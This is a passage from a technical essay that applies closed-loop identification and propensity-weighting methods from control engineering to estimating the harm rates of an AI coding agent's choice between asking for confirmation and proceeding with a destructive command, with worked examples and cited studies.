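| 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2.4% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

An error of 1 is as large as H₀ itself, and it produces the same bias as spectral analysis, which has no noise model.

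An analyst who doesn't know the form of the noise can use a very flexible model. For the simulated system where a simple noise model had given a biased estimate, Enqvist fitted a model with 50 terms for past outputs and 100 for past inputs. The result was fairly accurate, and simplifying that model afterwards improved it. A noise model that is only slightly too simple can still cause bias. Agüero, Goodwin and Van den Hof (2008), in *Virtual Closed Loop Identification*, simulated a loop whose noise needed a fourth-order model, and repeated the experiment 300 times with 10,000 readings each. Direct identification was biased with noise models of order zero to three and unbiased only with the fourth-order model.

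### Recording everything the agent used

For a harm predictor, a record of everything the agent used to make its choice plays the role of a correct noise model. If the running example's log included the hazard, an analyst could count harms separately for each kind of case and recover the rates of 20%, 5% and 1%. Averaging these over all cases gives the true rates of 4.8% for always proceeding and 1.8% for always asking. The log could instead record the text from which the agent picked up signs of the hazard, because among cases with the same text only chance decides whether the agent asks. This also requires that the agent could take either action given that text.

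Logs can fall short of this. Suppose a customer without backups uses the system prompt, the operator's text at the start of every session, to tell the agent to ask before deleting anything. If the log pools customers and omits their system prompts, asking will appear correlated with unrecoverable losses. In long sessions, the software may also drop or summarise early messages to save space. A log that keeps only the latest messages loses whatever the agent read before them, while a log that keeps everything doesn't show which parts the agent could still see.

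Many models also write hidden reasoning before they act. Leaving it out of the log does less damage, because the agent derived it from text it had already read. The omission matters if the reasoning is the only remaining record of a message that the software has since deleted. Human approvals are harder to deal with, since a user may refuse a command because of something that isn't in the session.

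A larger model can't make up for missing information. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how a simulated robot moves over ground with sticky patches. On new terrain, a network given a map of the patches scored 86.6, where 100 is a perfect prediction. A network without the map scored 42.2, and larger networks without it, with up to 15 times as many parameters, scored between 36.9 and 40.7.

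### Working back from the whole loop

Indirect identification uses the controller instead of a noise model. The analyst first measures how the temperature responds to the outside signal r with the thermostat running. This is an open-loop problem, because r is independent of the disturbances. The response of the whole loop is

G_c = G / (1 + FG)

and an analyst who knows F can solve this for the house:

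G = G_c / (1 − F G_c)

In the example, G_c is 2 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1, and the second formula gives the correct value, 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. The noise model can be wrong without biasing the estimate. Pelckmans notes that the data must meet the same identifiability conditions as for the direct method, though the two methods may still give different results on the same log.

The weak point is the controller. If the analyst assumes a value F̂ in place of the true F, the estimate Ĝ satisfies

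1/Ĝ = 1/G + F − F̂

Assuming 0.4 instead of 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.7, while 0.6 gives 2.5 and 0.9 gives 10. An error in the assumed value distorts the estimate more when the house responds strongly. If G were 20, assuming 0.52 instead of 0.5 would give 33, because the response of the whole loop would then depend much more on the thermostat than on the house. Real controllers also don't follow their formulas exactly. For example, a boiler has a maximum output, and Enqvist warns that such limits make the estimate less accurate.

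Even exact knowledge of the controller may not be enough. *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller* (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002) examines controllers with an integrator, such as a thermostat that keeps adjusting the heating until the temperature matches the dial. With such a thermostat, turning the dial up by one degree eventually raises the temperature by exactly one degree in any house, but an estimate from noisy data might be 0.99. That estimate implies a constant gap between the dial and the temperature, and an integrator responds to a constant gap by changing the heating without limit. The estimate is therefore consistent with the thermostat only if constant heating has no lasting effect on the house, and the thermostat could never settle in such a house. Codrons and colleagues prove that this failure is certain if the analyst starts from the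 temperature's response to the dial. It does not occur if the analyst starts from the heating's response to the dial and fits a stable model to it.

### Methods that don't need the controller

Joint input-output identification treats heating and temperature as two outputs of one system, driven by the outside signal r and the noise. The response of the temperature to r is G / (1 + FG), and the response of the heating is 1 / (1 + FG). Dividing the first by the second gives G without needing F, and in the example this is 1 / 0.5 = 2. But dividing one estimate by another is risky when the denominator is uncertain, and Meroi and colleagues cite a proof that the variance of such methods can be unbounded.

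The two-stage method avoids the division. The analyst first estimates how the heating responds to r, then uses this to calculate û, the part of the heating that came from the dial. In the second stage, the analyst fits the temperature to û instead of to the recorded heating. Since û depends only on r, it is independent of the weather. The rest of the heating still warms the house, so it acts as extra noise in the fit. *Closed loop identification of nonlinear systems*, by Linard, Anderson and De Bruyne, extends a two-step method to nonlinear systems and controllers.

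The two-stage method's advantage over direct identification is clearest when some influences are unrecorded. In *Identification in Dynamic Networks*, Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts give an example with eight connected signals, where the analyst wants to estimate the effect of signal 1 on signal 2. Signal 7 affects both the outcome and one of the other inputs in the model. The direct method needs a recording of signal 7, but the two-stage method gives a consistent estimate without one, as long as the outside signals vary enough and reach the outcome only through the recorded inputs. Analysts of deployment logs would need a similar outside signal, and research on instrumental variables addresses how to find one.

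In *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), Urban Forssell and Lennart Ljung described most of these methods as different forms of the same prediction-error method. In *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification* (2000), Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof calculated the random error of direct identification, the two-stage method and two other indirect methods, and found that it was the same for all four. Only the part of the heating that comes from the outside signal reduces this error. Of the four, only direct identification needs a correct noise model to reach this accuracy.

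Enqvist, by contrast, says that the indirect and two-stage methods are usually less accurate than the direct one. The two statements are compatible, because Gevers and colleagues' calculation applies in the limit where the amount of data and the complexity of the model both grow. They acknowledge that this limit may hide differences between the methods. With a simple model and a correct description of the noise, the direct method makes better use of the data.

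| Method | Needs a record of the outside signal | Needs the controller | Needs a correct noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | No | Yes |
| Indirect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint input-output | In most versions | No | Depends on the version |
| Two-stage | Yes | No | No |

### Direct and indirect fits with neural networks

*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) compares the approaches on a nonlinear system, a simulated robot that a controller steers towards a target. It fits three neural networks to 40 recorded runs. The first is an ordinary direct fit. The second is also direct, but its network can represent only systems that the known controller would keep stable. The third is an indirect fit with the same restriction. When the outside signal was weak, the ordinary direct fit explained 83.7% of the variation in the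 robot's position with the controller switched off, the restricted direct fit 89.3%, and the indirect fit 93.8%. With the controller on, all three explained more than 99%.

Meroi and colleagues extended the work in 2026 to noise that persists from one moment to the next. They scored each model on 100 test runs. A score of 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the run's average position, and a negative score is worse than that. They also added a generic network that used the known controller in training but lacked the stability restriction.

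| Model | Controller off, low noise | Controller off, high noise | Controller on, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, generic network | 72.3 | −36.2 | 43.5 |
| Known controller, generic network | 78.9 | −86.1 | 30.3 |
| Direct, restricted network | 82.9 | −7.0 | 87.8 |
| Indirect, restricted network | 86.7 | 60.9 | 82.7 |

Under high noise, the restricted direct model had the best score with the original controller running and was useless without it. A developer who tested only with that controller running would have chosen the direct model over the indirect one. The direct model also failed without the controller when the data was noise-free but the outside signal was weak. It scored 95.3 with the controller on and −27.6 with it off, compared with 96.5 and 64.4 for the indirect model. The gap narrowed as the outside signal grew stronger.

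The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct identification, because neither direct model accounted for the lingering noise. The theory predicts bias in that situation, and the experiment didn't test a direct fit with a good noise model. Knowing the controller was not enough by itself, since the generic network that used this knowledge had the worst score under high noise.

For nonlinear systems, the indirect method is only approximately correct. Meroi and colleagues show that its remaining bias grows with the square of the noise, so halving a small amount of noise cuts the bias to about a quarter. In the direct method, the correlation that causes the bias appears at first order. Both papers prove consistency only for linear systems and use simulated systems with numerical controls, so they support conclusions about AI agents only by analogy.

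### Weighting by the agent's own probabilities

An agent built on a language model usually samples its words at random, so the same text can lead it to ask one time and proceed another. The random numbers used for sampling come from outside the loop and are independent of the hazard, so they can serve as the outside signal, with the language model as the known controller.

Suppose the log omits the hazard but stores a propensity for each case, which is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action in that situation. Inverse propensity weighting counts each case 1/propensity times. If the agent chose an action it takes only one time in ten, the case counts ten times, because it stands for nine similar cases in which the agent did something else, as well as itself.

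| Recorded action | Propensity | Cases | Harms | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 0.9 | 1,800 | 90 | 1.11 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Asked | 0.1 | 800 | 8 | 10 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Proceeded | 0.1 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Proceeded | 0.9 | 7,200 | 72 | 1.11 | 8,000 | 80 |

The weighted harm rate is (100 + 80) / 10,000 = 1.8% for asking and (400 + 80) / 10,000 = 4.8% for proceeding. These are the true rates, even though the calculation doesn't use the hazard. The 95% confidence interval for always proceeding runs from 3.6% to 6.0%. Sorting the cases by hazard would give 3.7% to 5.9%, so leaving the hazard out loses very little precision in this example.

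The propensity must be the real probability in each case, because a 90% average can hide very different probabilities in individual cases. If nine in ten hazardous cases contained a sign that always made the agent ask, and the tenth contained none and always made it proceed, every propensity would be 1 and weighting would change nothing. Adding up the weighted cases provides a partial check. The total should be about 10,000 for each action, as it is in the table. With propensities of 1, the totals would be only 2,600 for asking and 7,400 for proceeding.

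A developer can use the same weights to predict the effect of an update before releasing it. The updated agent asks in half of hazardous cases, so it proceeds in those cases five times as often as the old agent and asks 0.5/0.9 times as often. Applying these ratios to the old log gives 40 × 5 + 90 × 0.5/0.9 = 250 harms in hazardous cases, plus 80 in benign ones, for a total of 330, which is exactly the number the updated agent would cause. To get the ratios, the developer only has to run the updated agent on the old sessions' text and record how often it asks, without carrying out any commands.

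Weighting also lets a monitor learn from information that it never receives, such as the tool results hidden from Anthropic's monitor. A developer could calculate the propensities from the agent's full text and use them to weight the training data, but train and run the monitor on the reduced record. If the developer logged a single probability with each decision, they could then delete the private text.

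The weighted rates suit a monitor that helps choose between the actions. But only 1.5% of the commands this agent decides to run without asking cause harm, so the weighted rate of 4.8% is about three times too high as a forecast for those commands.

### Finding out how likely the agent was to ask

Software that runs a language model can report the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word. But the agent could ask for confirmation in countless ways, such as "Shall I go ahead?" or "This will discard your changes, is that all right?" Its propensity to ask is the total probability of all of them, and the sentence it actually wrote may account for only a tiny part of that total.

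The developer can estimate the propensity by resampling. This means restoring the exact text the agent could see, generating many alternative responses without carrying them out, and counting how often the agent asks. The model version and sampling settings must also be the same as in the original run. If the agent asks in 10 of 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the propensity is about 6% to 17%, so the weight could be from 6 to 18.

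It takes less compute to keep generating responses until one matches the recorded action. If the propensity is p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so the number of attempts is an unbiased estimate of the weight. In the running example, this would take about 20,000 responses for the whole log, or two per case. The extra randomness would widen the interval for always proceeding from 3.6–6.0% to about 3.1–6.5%.

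Hidden reasoning complicates this. Once an agent has written "I should check with the user first" in its reasoning, it will almost certainly ask, so the token probabilities of the question itself are close to 1. Using these probabilities as propensities would leave the misleading rates almost unchanged. The chance event that led to the question happened while the agent was writing its reasoning, so resampling has to start before the reasoning does.

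Weighting by the agent's propensities alone gives the wrong estimate when a user also decides which commands run. Suppose the surrounding software also shows each command to a user, who approves 95% of the benign ones and half of the hazardous ones. Now only 100 hazardous commands run, and 20 harms follow them, while 68 harms follow the benign commands. The weighted estimate is (20 × 10 + 68 × 1.11) / 10,000, or 2.8%, instead of the correct 4.8%. The correct propensity for a command that ran is the agent's probability of proposing it multiplied by the user's probability of approving it. The log doesn't contain the user's probability, and human approvals can't be resampled to estimate it.

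### When propensities are small

A small propensity gives a few cases very large weights. If the agent proceeded in 1% of hazardous cases, there would be 20 such cases with about four harms, and each harm would add one percentage point to the estimate. At 0.1%, each harm would add ten points. A log would then contain about two such cases, and about two thirds of logs would contain no harm among them. The estimate would be about 0.8% in those logs and more than 10% in the others. It would be right on average across logs but never close to 4.8% in any one of them, and most logs would make proceeding look safe.

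Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping biases the estimate in a way that can matter for safety. If the agent proceeds in 1% of hazardous cases and the analyst caps weights at 20, the estimate for always proceeding is (4 × 20 + 80) / 10,000 = 1.6%. That is lower than the 1.8% for always asking, so the dangerous action looks safer again. Because a careful agent seldom takes dangerous actions, the largest weights often belong to the cases that matter most.

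Small propensities are also hard to measure. If the program that sorts the resampled responses mistakes 1% of questions for commands, an agent that proceeds 1% of the time will appear to do so about 2% of the time, which halves the weight. Predicting a new agent's behaviour over a whole run is harder still, because it means multiplying the ratios for every decision. With a ratio of five at each step, a run of ten decisions would have a weight of nearly ten million. Estimating the effect of one action requires only the weight for that action, if the recorded agent then carries on as usual.

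### Using both kinds of knowledge

A doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with propensities. Let m be the model's predicted probability of harm if the agent proceeds in a given case, y the recorded outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none) and p the propensity. The estimate for always proceeding is

average of m over all cases + (1/N) × Σ (y − m) / p

where N is the number of cases and the sum covers only those in which the agent proceeded. The first term is the model's answer, and the second uses the weighted cases to correct its errors. If the model is right, the errors average to zero and wrong weights do no harm. If the propensities are right, the correction removes the model's error entirely.

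| | Correct propensities | Same average propensity for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct harm rate for each kind of case | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Same average harm rate for every case | 4.8% | 1.5% |

In practice, the model and the estimated propensities are both likely to be slightly wrong. Suppose the model predicts a 15% rate of harm from proceeding in hazardous cases when the true rate is 20%, and the estimated propensity in those cases is 0.11 when the true value is 0.10. The model alone gives 3.8%, weighting alone gives 4.4%, and combining them gives 4.7%. The bias of the combined estimate depends on the product of the two errors, which is small when both are small.

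Agüero and colleagues found a similar pattern in control engineering. Their method uses an assumed controller that may differ from the real one. For linear systems, its bias is approximately proportional to the product of the errors in the noise model and the assumed controller, so the bias is small at any frequency where either one is accurate. In their simulation, they replaced the real controller with a constant and used the simplest noise model. The bias was small because the constant was close to the real controller at the frequencies that mattered.

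The two errors can also have a common cause. If users refuse commands because of something they know that isn't in the log, the harm rates and the propensities are both wrong in the same cases, so combining them gives little protection.

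## How much deliberate randomness is needed, and what does it cost?

A developer can get around hidden knowledge by letting a random number decide whether the agent asks or proceeds. The choice is then unrelated to anything the agent or the user knows, including what the log doesn't record. Engineers call this independent variation "excitation", and for linear systems they have worked out how much of it an experiment needs. With an AI agent, however, some of the randomly chosen actions will be dangerous.

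### Persistent excitation

A test signal has to vary enough to tell different effects apart. If someone turns up the heating and leaves it there for months, almost all of the log shows how warm the house ends up and almost none of it shows how quickly it warms. A signal u is persistently exciting of order n if

average of (α₁u(t−1) + … + αₙu(t−n))² > 0

for every set of weights α that are not all zero. In other words, no fixed weighted sum of n successive values cancels out. A constant signal has order one, because the difference between two successive values is always zero. A steady oscillation has order two, and independent random values have every order.

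Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković prove in *Informative data* that, in a closed loop, a simpler controller requires an outside signal of higher order. Consider a model in which temperature depends on the last five temperatures and the last five heating levels. A thermostat that reacts only to the current reading needs an outside signal of order five. One that also uses the two previous readings needs a signal of order three, and one that uses the five previous readings needs none.

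Variation in the heating is not enough to identify its effect. With the thermostat u = −0.5y, random weather makes the heating persistently exciting of every order, yet the log still fits a model in which heating does nothing. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) give the same warning about simple controllers in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification with Output Perturbation Limits*.

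These are theorems about linear systems. The counterpart for the coding agent is a random choice between asking and proceeding, with a non-negligible probability of each in every situation.

### Why a longer log can contain less information

Gevers and colleagues give a formula for the random error that remains when the excitation is sufficient. At each frequency, the variance of the estimated response is approximately

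cov(Ĝ) ≈ (n / N) × (Φ_v / Φ_uʳ)

where n is the order of the model, N is the number of readings and Φ_v is the power of the disturbances. Φ_uʳ is the part of the heating's power that comes from the outside signal. The part that comes from the thermostat's reactions to the weather does not appear.

For the house with G = 2, F = 0.5 and Φ_v = 1, a quarter of the outside signal's power reaches the heating. With a model of order 10, the formula gives:

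| Power of the outside signal | Part of the heating's power that comes from it | Readings needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 400 |

A log of 10,000 readings with the strongest signal gives half the standard error of a log of 100,000 readings with the weakest. A more reactive thermostat increases the number of readings needed because it also counteracts the test signal. If F rises from 0.5 to 2, the number needed in the third row rises from 4,000 to 25,000.

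If an analyst already knew exactly how the disturbances behave, the thermostat's reactions would help, and all of the heating's power would reduce the error. Gevers and colleagues call this case unrealistic. An analyst usually has to estimate the disturbances from the same log, and if the heating varies only because of the weather, the analyst can't separate its effect from that of the disturbances.

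The formula assumes a very flexible model and a very long log. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, warns that applying it to small models has sometimes led to wrong conclusions. The flexibility assumption is also why the first row is hopeless. A complicated thermostat can sometimes make up for a missing signal, but no fixed thermostat is complicated enough for a model of unlimited flexibility.

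### The price in the running example

Suppose that in some episodes a fair coin decides whether the agent asks or proceeds. The true harm rates are 1.8% and 4.8%, so the difference to measure is 3 percentage points. With m episodes for each action, the squared standard error of the measured difference is

(0.018 × 0.982 + 0.048 × 0.952) / m = 0.0634 / m

A standard error of 0.5 percentage points therefore requires about 2,535 episodes per action, or 5,070 in all. If the developer randomises 5% of episodes, the log will contain roughly 101,000 episodes. The other 96,000 only make the misleading rates of 3.8% and 1.5% more precise, unless the developer has another way to correct them.

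The agent's usual policy causes harm in 2.1% of episodes, which would be 106 of the 5,070 episodes. Using the coin instead causes harm in 3.3%, or 167. The experiment therefore causes about 61 additional harms, nearly all in hazardous cases where the agent would have asked.

Halving the standard error quadruples the cost:

| Standard error of the difference | Randomised episodes | Whole log, if 5% are randomised | Additional harms |
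|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,270 | 25,000 | 15 |
| 0.5 points | 5,070 | 101,000 | 61 |
| 0.25 points | 20,280 | 406,000 | 243 |

The top row is usually enough to establish that asking is safer, since the difference is three times its standard error. Engineers now often plan experiments by first deciding how accurate the model has to be for its purpose, then looking for the least costly experiment that achieves that accuracy. Gevers describes this as "least costly" identification. One version defines the cost as the loss of control performance that the test signal causes. For a monitor, the cost would be the additional harms.

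A coin that makes the agent ask nine times in ten causes less harm than a fair coin. With this coin, a standard error of 0.5 points takes about 19,000 randomised episodes, but on average they cause no additional harm. In hazardous cases, the agent asks exactly as often as it already did. In benign cases, it asks far more often, which adds about 12,000 questions but does not affect the harm rate. In practice, people who face many needless questions may stop reading them, and the 5% harm rate after asking would then rise.

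#### Randomising in one direction only

A developer who is unwilling to remove any confirmations at random can instead let the agent choose, then randomly replace some of its decisions to proceed with a question. In 10,000 cases, the agent decides to proceed 7,400 times, and 112 harms follow, a rate of 1.51%. If it asked in all 7,400 cases instead, there would be 82 harms, or 1.11%. The experiment therefore makes people safer while it runs, preventing about one harm for every 250 questions it adds.

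The effect is small because only 2.7% of these cases are hazardous. It is also hard to measure because, with 6,300 cases per action, the standard error is 0.2 points, half the size of the effect.

The result doesn't cover the 2,600 cases in which the agent asks of its own accord. If it proceeded in those cases, the harm rate would rise from 3.8% to 14.2%. Asking therefore lowers harm there by 10.4 points, 26 times the 0.4-point reduction in the result, so a developer who concluded from that result that most existing confirmations were a nuisance would be wrong. One-sided randomisation can justify adding confirmations but not removing them.

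### Keeping a good regulator and adding noise

Engineers face a similar conflict when a test signal disturbs a factory or a ship. Gustavsson and colleagues showed in 1976 that if the output has to stay within limits during the experiment, the best experiment can be one that leaves the controller on, even though feedback makes the data harder to analyze.

The small house model from their survey shows why. Its temperature gap follows y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + u(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) has variance 1. Suppose the residents will tolerate a temperature variance of at most 1.25.

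| Thermostat | Variance with no test signal | Variance of the largest test signal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.26 | None |
| u = −0.5y | 1.19 | 0.05 |
| u = −0.9y | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With the thermostat off, the weather alone exceeds the limit. The last thermostat cancels each gap within an hour, which is the best any regulator can do because new shocks are unpredictable. It therefore allows the largest test signal within the limit. The error in the estimated effect of heating depends on that signal, so this thermostat needs a fifth as much data as the middle one.

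Gustavsson and colleagues proved that for a system of this kind, the most informative experiment uses the best regulator and adds as much random noise as the limit on the temperature allows. Switching between two suitable regulators does equally well, and an open-loop experiment does worse except in a special case. If the limit applies to the heating instead, an open-loop experiment can be as good as a closed-loop one. *Choosing Between Open- and Closed-Loop Experiments in Linear System Identification* (Agüero and Goodwin, 2007) extended both conclusions to broad classes of linear systems.

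A sea trial by Gustavsson and colleagues gives some practical support. They compared two experiments on a loaded supertanker in the Indian Ocean. In one, the crew varied the rudder without feedback for 78 minutes. In the other, an automatic regulator steered for 59 minutes while a random disturbance moved the rudder. The two resulting models had comparable accuracy. With the regulator, the variance of the rudder signal was about four times as large, but the variance of the ship's heading was only a quarter as large. The regulator therefore allowed more forceful testing with less disturbance to the course.

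Gevers reports a simulation to find the strongest feedback that would keep a system stable. The true limit was 2.2. Cautious estimates from 1,000 readings averaged 1.36 in open-loop experiments and 2.04 in closed-loop experiments with the same output variance.

#### Does this work as a model for safe experiments?

The 1976 result supports experiments that leave existing protections in place. For example, a developer who wants to vary whether the agent asks might first set up automatic backups so that a wrong choice does less damage. But the thermostat analogy is weaker here, because backups change the harm rates that the experiment is meant to measure, while a better thermostat doesn't change how the house responds to heating. The experiment's findings would hold for a deployment with backups but could badly understate the danger of one without them.

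Finding the system's best regulator also requires knowing the system, and Gustavsson and colleagues admit that somebody who knows the system has no need to identify it. They suggest using existing knowledge to reduce the output's variance, then adding noise. Gevers describes a two-step version, in which engineers get a rough model from a quick preliminary experiment and use it to design the main one. This procedure gave significant savings in two benchmark problems.

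Hu and colleagues update the design continuously. Their method adds a small push to the controller's signal at every step, and the user limits how far the push may move the output. The method uses its current estimate of the system to calculate which pushes are allowed, then selects the most informative one, which is always either the largest allowed push up or the largest allowed push down. In 100 simulated runs, an ordinary random test signal often moved the output by more than 25% of its target value. The new method brought the disturbance within the user's limits after a few steps, but tighter limits led to larger errors in the estimate of the system.

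The limit is calculated from an estimate, so a bad estimate makes the limit wrong. The method started with 200 readings without any push. A bad early estimate would then have moved the output slightly too far, whereas an agent's first mistaken deletion may do all the harm. A variance limit also trades large deviations against small ones, so many slight discomforts can outweigh one serious one. A similar budget for an agent would have to limit the worst outcome as well as the average.

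### Adding noise to a live predictor

Small random changes are easier to accept than large ones, and they can be enough when the system produces numbers. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes using them to detect feedback in deployed predictive models. In its example, a search engine uses a classifier to estimate whether a result is news. If the estimate is high, the search engine features the result, more people click on it, and the clicks raise the next estimate. Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be similar even without this loop, so their correlation cannot reveal it.

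The method adds random noise ν to each prediction before the system uses it. If tomorrow's prediction depends on ν, the prediction must have affected the world, because nothing else connects the two. When the effect is linear with slope β, the estimate is

β̂ = Cov(tomorrow's prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

and its variance is approximately

Var(tomorrow's prediction) / (n × Var(ν))

where n is the number of examples. As in the formula for the house, the error depends on the ratio of natural variation to deliberate variation. If tomorrow's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.1, then 50,000 examples give a standard error of 0.045.

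An analyst can reduce the error without adding more noise. Today's prediction is usually a good guide to tomorrow's, so Wager and colleagues first estimate tomorrow's prediction from today's and subtract that estimate from the actual value. If today's prediction explains 90% of the variation in tomorrow's, the standard error falls to 0.014. A similar extension handles nonlinear effects.

The search company was about to connect the classifier more closely to other systems, and its engineers worried that this would create harmful feedback loops. Wager and colleagues ran the pilot study on about 100,000 historical records, without adding noise to live predictions. They fitted the classifier on half the records and simulated feedback in the other half, using about six rules that raised certain features at random after a high prediction. The simulation ran for five periods with a noise level of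 0.1 in log-odds, which would typically move a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points.

The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, even though the simulated rules broke the method's assumption that feedback adds to the next prediction. However, the researchers had specified where to expect a jump. The method also recovers how feedback varies with the prediction, but not its overall level. The pilot shows that the method can detect feedback of a realistic size in realistic data if real feedback resembles the simulated rules.

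Small noise reveals less when a threshold turns a prediction into an action, because it then changes the decision only in borderline cases.

### How quickly the noise can shrink

An agent that improves from its own experience has to balance learning against doing its job. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, settled how the cost grows for a standard problem in control, the linear-quadratic regulator. The system follows

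x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where x is the state, u the control and w random noise. The controller doesn't know A or B, and it pays a cost that depends on the squares of x and u. Its regret is the total cost it pays beyond that of the best linear controller, which somebody who knew A and B could have used from the start.

It has been proved that no method can make the regret over T steps grow more slowly than √T. A simple method achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The controller acts as if its current model were correct, adds random noise, and refits the model each time the log has doubled in length, using less noise after each refit.

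The square root comes from balancing two sources of performance loss. Ignoring constants, adding noise with variance σ² causes a loss of σ²T over T steps. The fitted model's squared error is about 1/(σ²T), so acting on that model for T steps causes a loss of about 1/σ². The sum is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, which makes each loss equal to √T. Running the system 100 times as long multiplies the total loss from learning by ten and cuts the loss per step to a tenth.

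The noise is necessary because a controller that always sets u = Kx produces the same ambiguity as the unchanging thermostat. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Additive Exploration* (2023) finds that simple added noise also achieves the √T rate when the controller can measure only part of the state. That setting is closer to the case of a hidden hazard.

The result is encouraging for long-running systems, but it depends on features that the coding agent lacks. The controller starts from a rule that already keeps the system stable, and a small push does only a little damage, whereas a destructive command can't be scaled down. Simchowitz and Foster also note that naive exploration can be exponentially slow in general problems with many steps. If a safe procedure has ten steps and an agent picks each correct step with probability one half, it will complete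 the procedure about once in 1,000 runs.

A single choice between asking and proceeding is easier in that, when one action is clearly better, an agent can soon stop testing the other, and regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of decisions. A monitor's developer may still have to keep testing, because harm rates can change when users or their projects change.

### Does an agent's sampling already supply the excitation?

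Added noise is unnecessary if ordinary operation already varies enough. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for nonlinear systems in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*. If data from the best policy would determine the unknown properties of the system, the controller needs no deliberate noise after an initial phase of exploration, and its regret grows only as a power of log T. Otherwise, their bound grows with the square root of T. The theorem concerns deterministic policies that see the full state, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

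A language model that samples its output supplies excitation wherever both actions have a substantial probability. If the log stores the true propensities, an analyst can use every case by weighting it. The table shows how many ordinary cases the analyst would then need to measure the 3-point difference with a standard error of 0.5 points, depending on how often the agent proceeds in hazardous cases. The calculation holds the agent's behaviour in benign cases fixed.

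| Chance that the agent proceeds in a hazardous case | Logged cases needed | Hazardous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,300 | 730 |
| 10% | 19,000 | 370 |
| 1% | 150,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 290 |

The original agent, with its 10%, needs about 19,000 cases and no experiment, compared with 101,000 cases when a coin decides 5% of them and the analyst ignores the rest. Recording propensities should therefore come before any deliberate randomisation.

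When the agent is nearly certain, sampling supplies hardly any excitation, and the required log becomes impractically long. The last column shows that near-certainty does not reduce the number of harms needed to get the information. In each of the last two rows, about 300 hazardous commands must run, causing about 60 harms, but the agent takes much longer to produce them. These harms would have happened in ordinary operation. An experiment that raised the agent's chance of proceeding would produce the same evidence sooner, but it would cause harms that otherwise might never have occurred.

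An agent also tends to be uncertain when the signs of danger are ambiguous, so its sampling gives the most evidence about ambiguous cases and little or none about the most obvious dangers.

A developer could increase the variation by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. If the decision depended on a single choice between two words, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 3%. But the higher temperature would also affect every other word, and could produce new kinds of wrong commands. A cleaner method is for the surrounding software to draw a random number when the agent reaches the decision, and to record both the number and the probability it used.

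### Experiments in sandboxes and simulators

Some actions are too dangerous to choose at random even once, such as deleting a company's only customer database. A developer can try such actions on copies of files and servers in a sandbox, or in a simulator that calculates the consequences. ReGuard, the driving guardrail, learned from mostly random steering this way without endangering anybody.

A sandbox also solves the problem of the missing hazard, because the experimenters build the cases and know which ones are hazardous. In the running example, about 2,100 hazardous trials of each action would measure the 15-point difference between asking and proceeding with a standard error of one point. The sandbox doesn't need a realistic share of hazardous cases. If half of its cases were hazardous, always proceeding would do harm in 10.5% of them and always asking in 3%. Weighting the harm rates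 in hazardous and non-hazardous cases by their realistic shares, 20% and 80%, would recover the overall rates of 4.8% for proceeding and 1.8% for asking.

The 20% share of hazardous cases has to be measured in deployment. A developer could pick 1,000 real cases at random and have someone check whether the uncommitted changes exist elsewhere and whether anyone needs them. The 95% confidence interval for the share would then be about 17.5% to 22.5%. If the sandbox's harm rates are right, the harm rate for always proceeding would be between 4.3% and 5.3%.

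Those harm rates depend more on the hidden causes of harm than on how the sandbox looks. The sandbox's projects must therefore contain work that exists nowhere else, and other people or programs must depend on some of the files. If the sandbox backs up everything, a destructive command will seem harmless. The agent's tendency to ask matters less, since the experimenters assign the action, but it does matter for harm several steps later, which depends on what the agent does next.

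Users' behavior is harder to reproduce than their files. The 5% harm rate after asking depends on how often users approve a command they should refuse. Simulated users who always refused would make asking look perfectly safe, and paid testers may be careless with files that aren't theirs.

Experimenters can test real hazards by copying a user's project when the agent proposes a command, running the command only in the copy, and comparing the copy with the original. This shows what the command would destroy, but not whether the loss would matter to anyone. The method doesn't work for sending an email or changing another company's server, because the copy doesn't include the people and machines that would respond.

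One-sided randomisation can partly check a sandbox. A developer can use the sandbox's harm rates, together with an estimate of how many hazards the agent misses, to predict how much harm should fall when software adds questions to cases where the agent would have proceeded. The developer can then test that prediction on real users without removing any protection. If the prediction fails, something in the sandbox or the estimate is wrong, but even if it holds, the harm rates could still be wrong for hazards the agent recognises, because the test includes none of those cases.

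## Can variation that already exists replace an experiment?

Developers vary their agents for many reasons besides research, such as trying new instructions, releasing updates to some customers before others, and sending requests to a backup model when servers are busy. If one of these changes shifts how often the agent asks, for reasons unrelated to the hazard, an analyst may be able to use it in place of random assignment. Economists call such sources of variation instrumental variables, or instruments, and have used them since the 1920s.

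### How an instrument works

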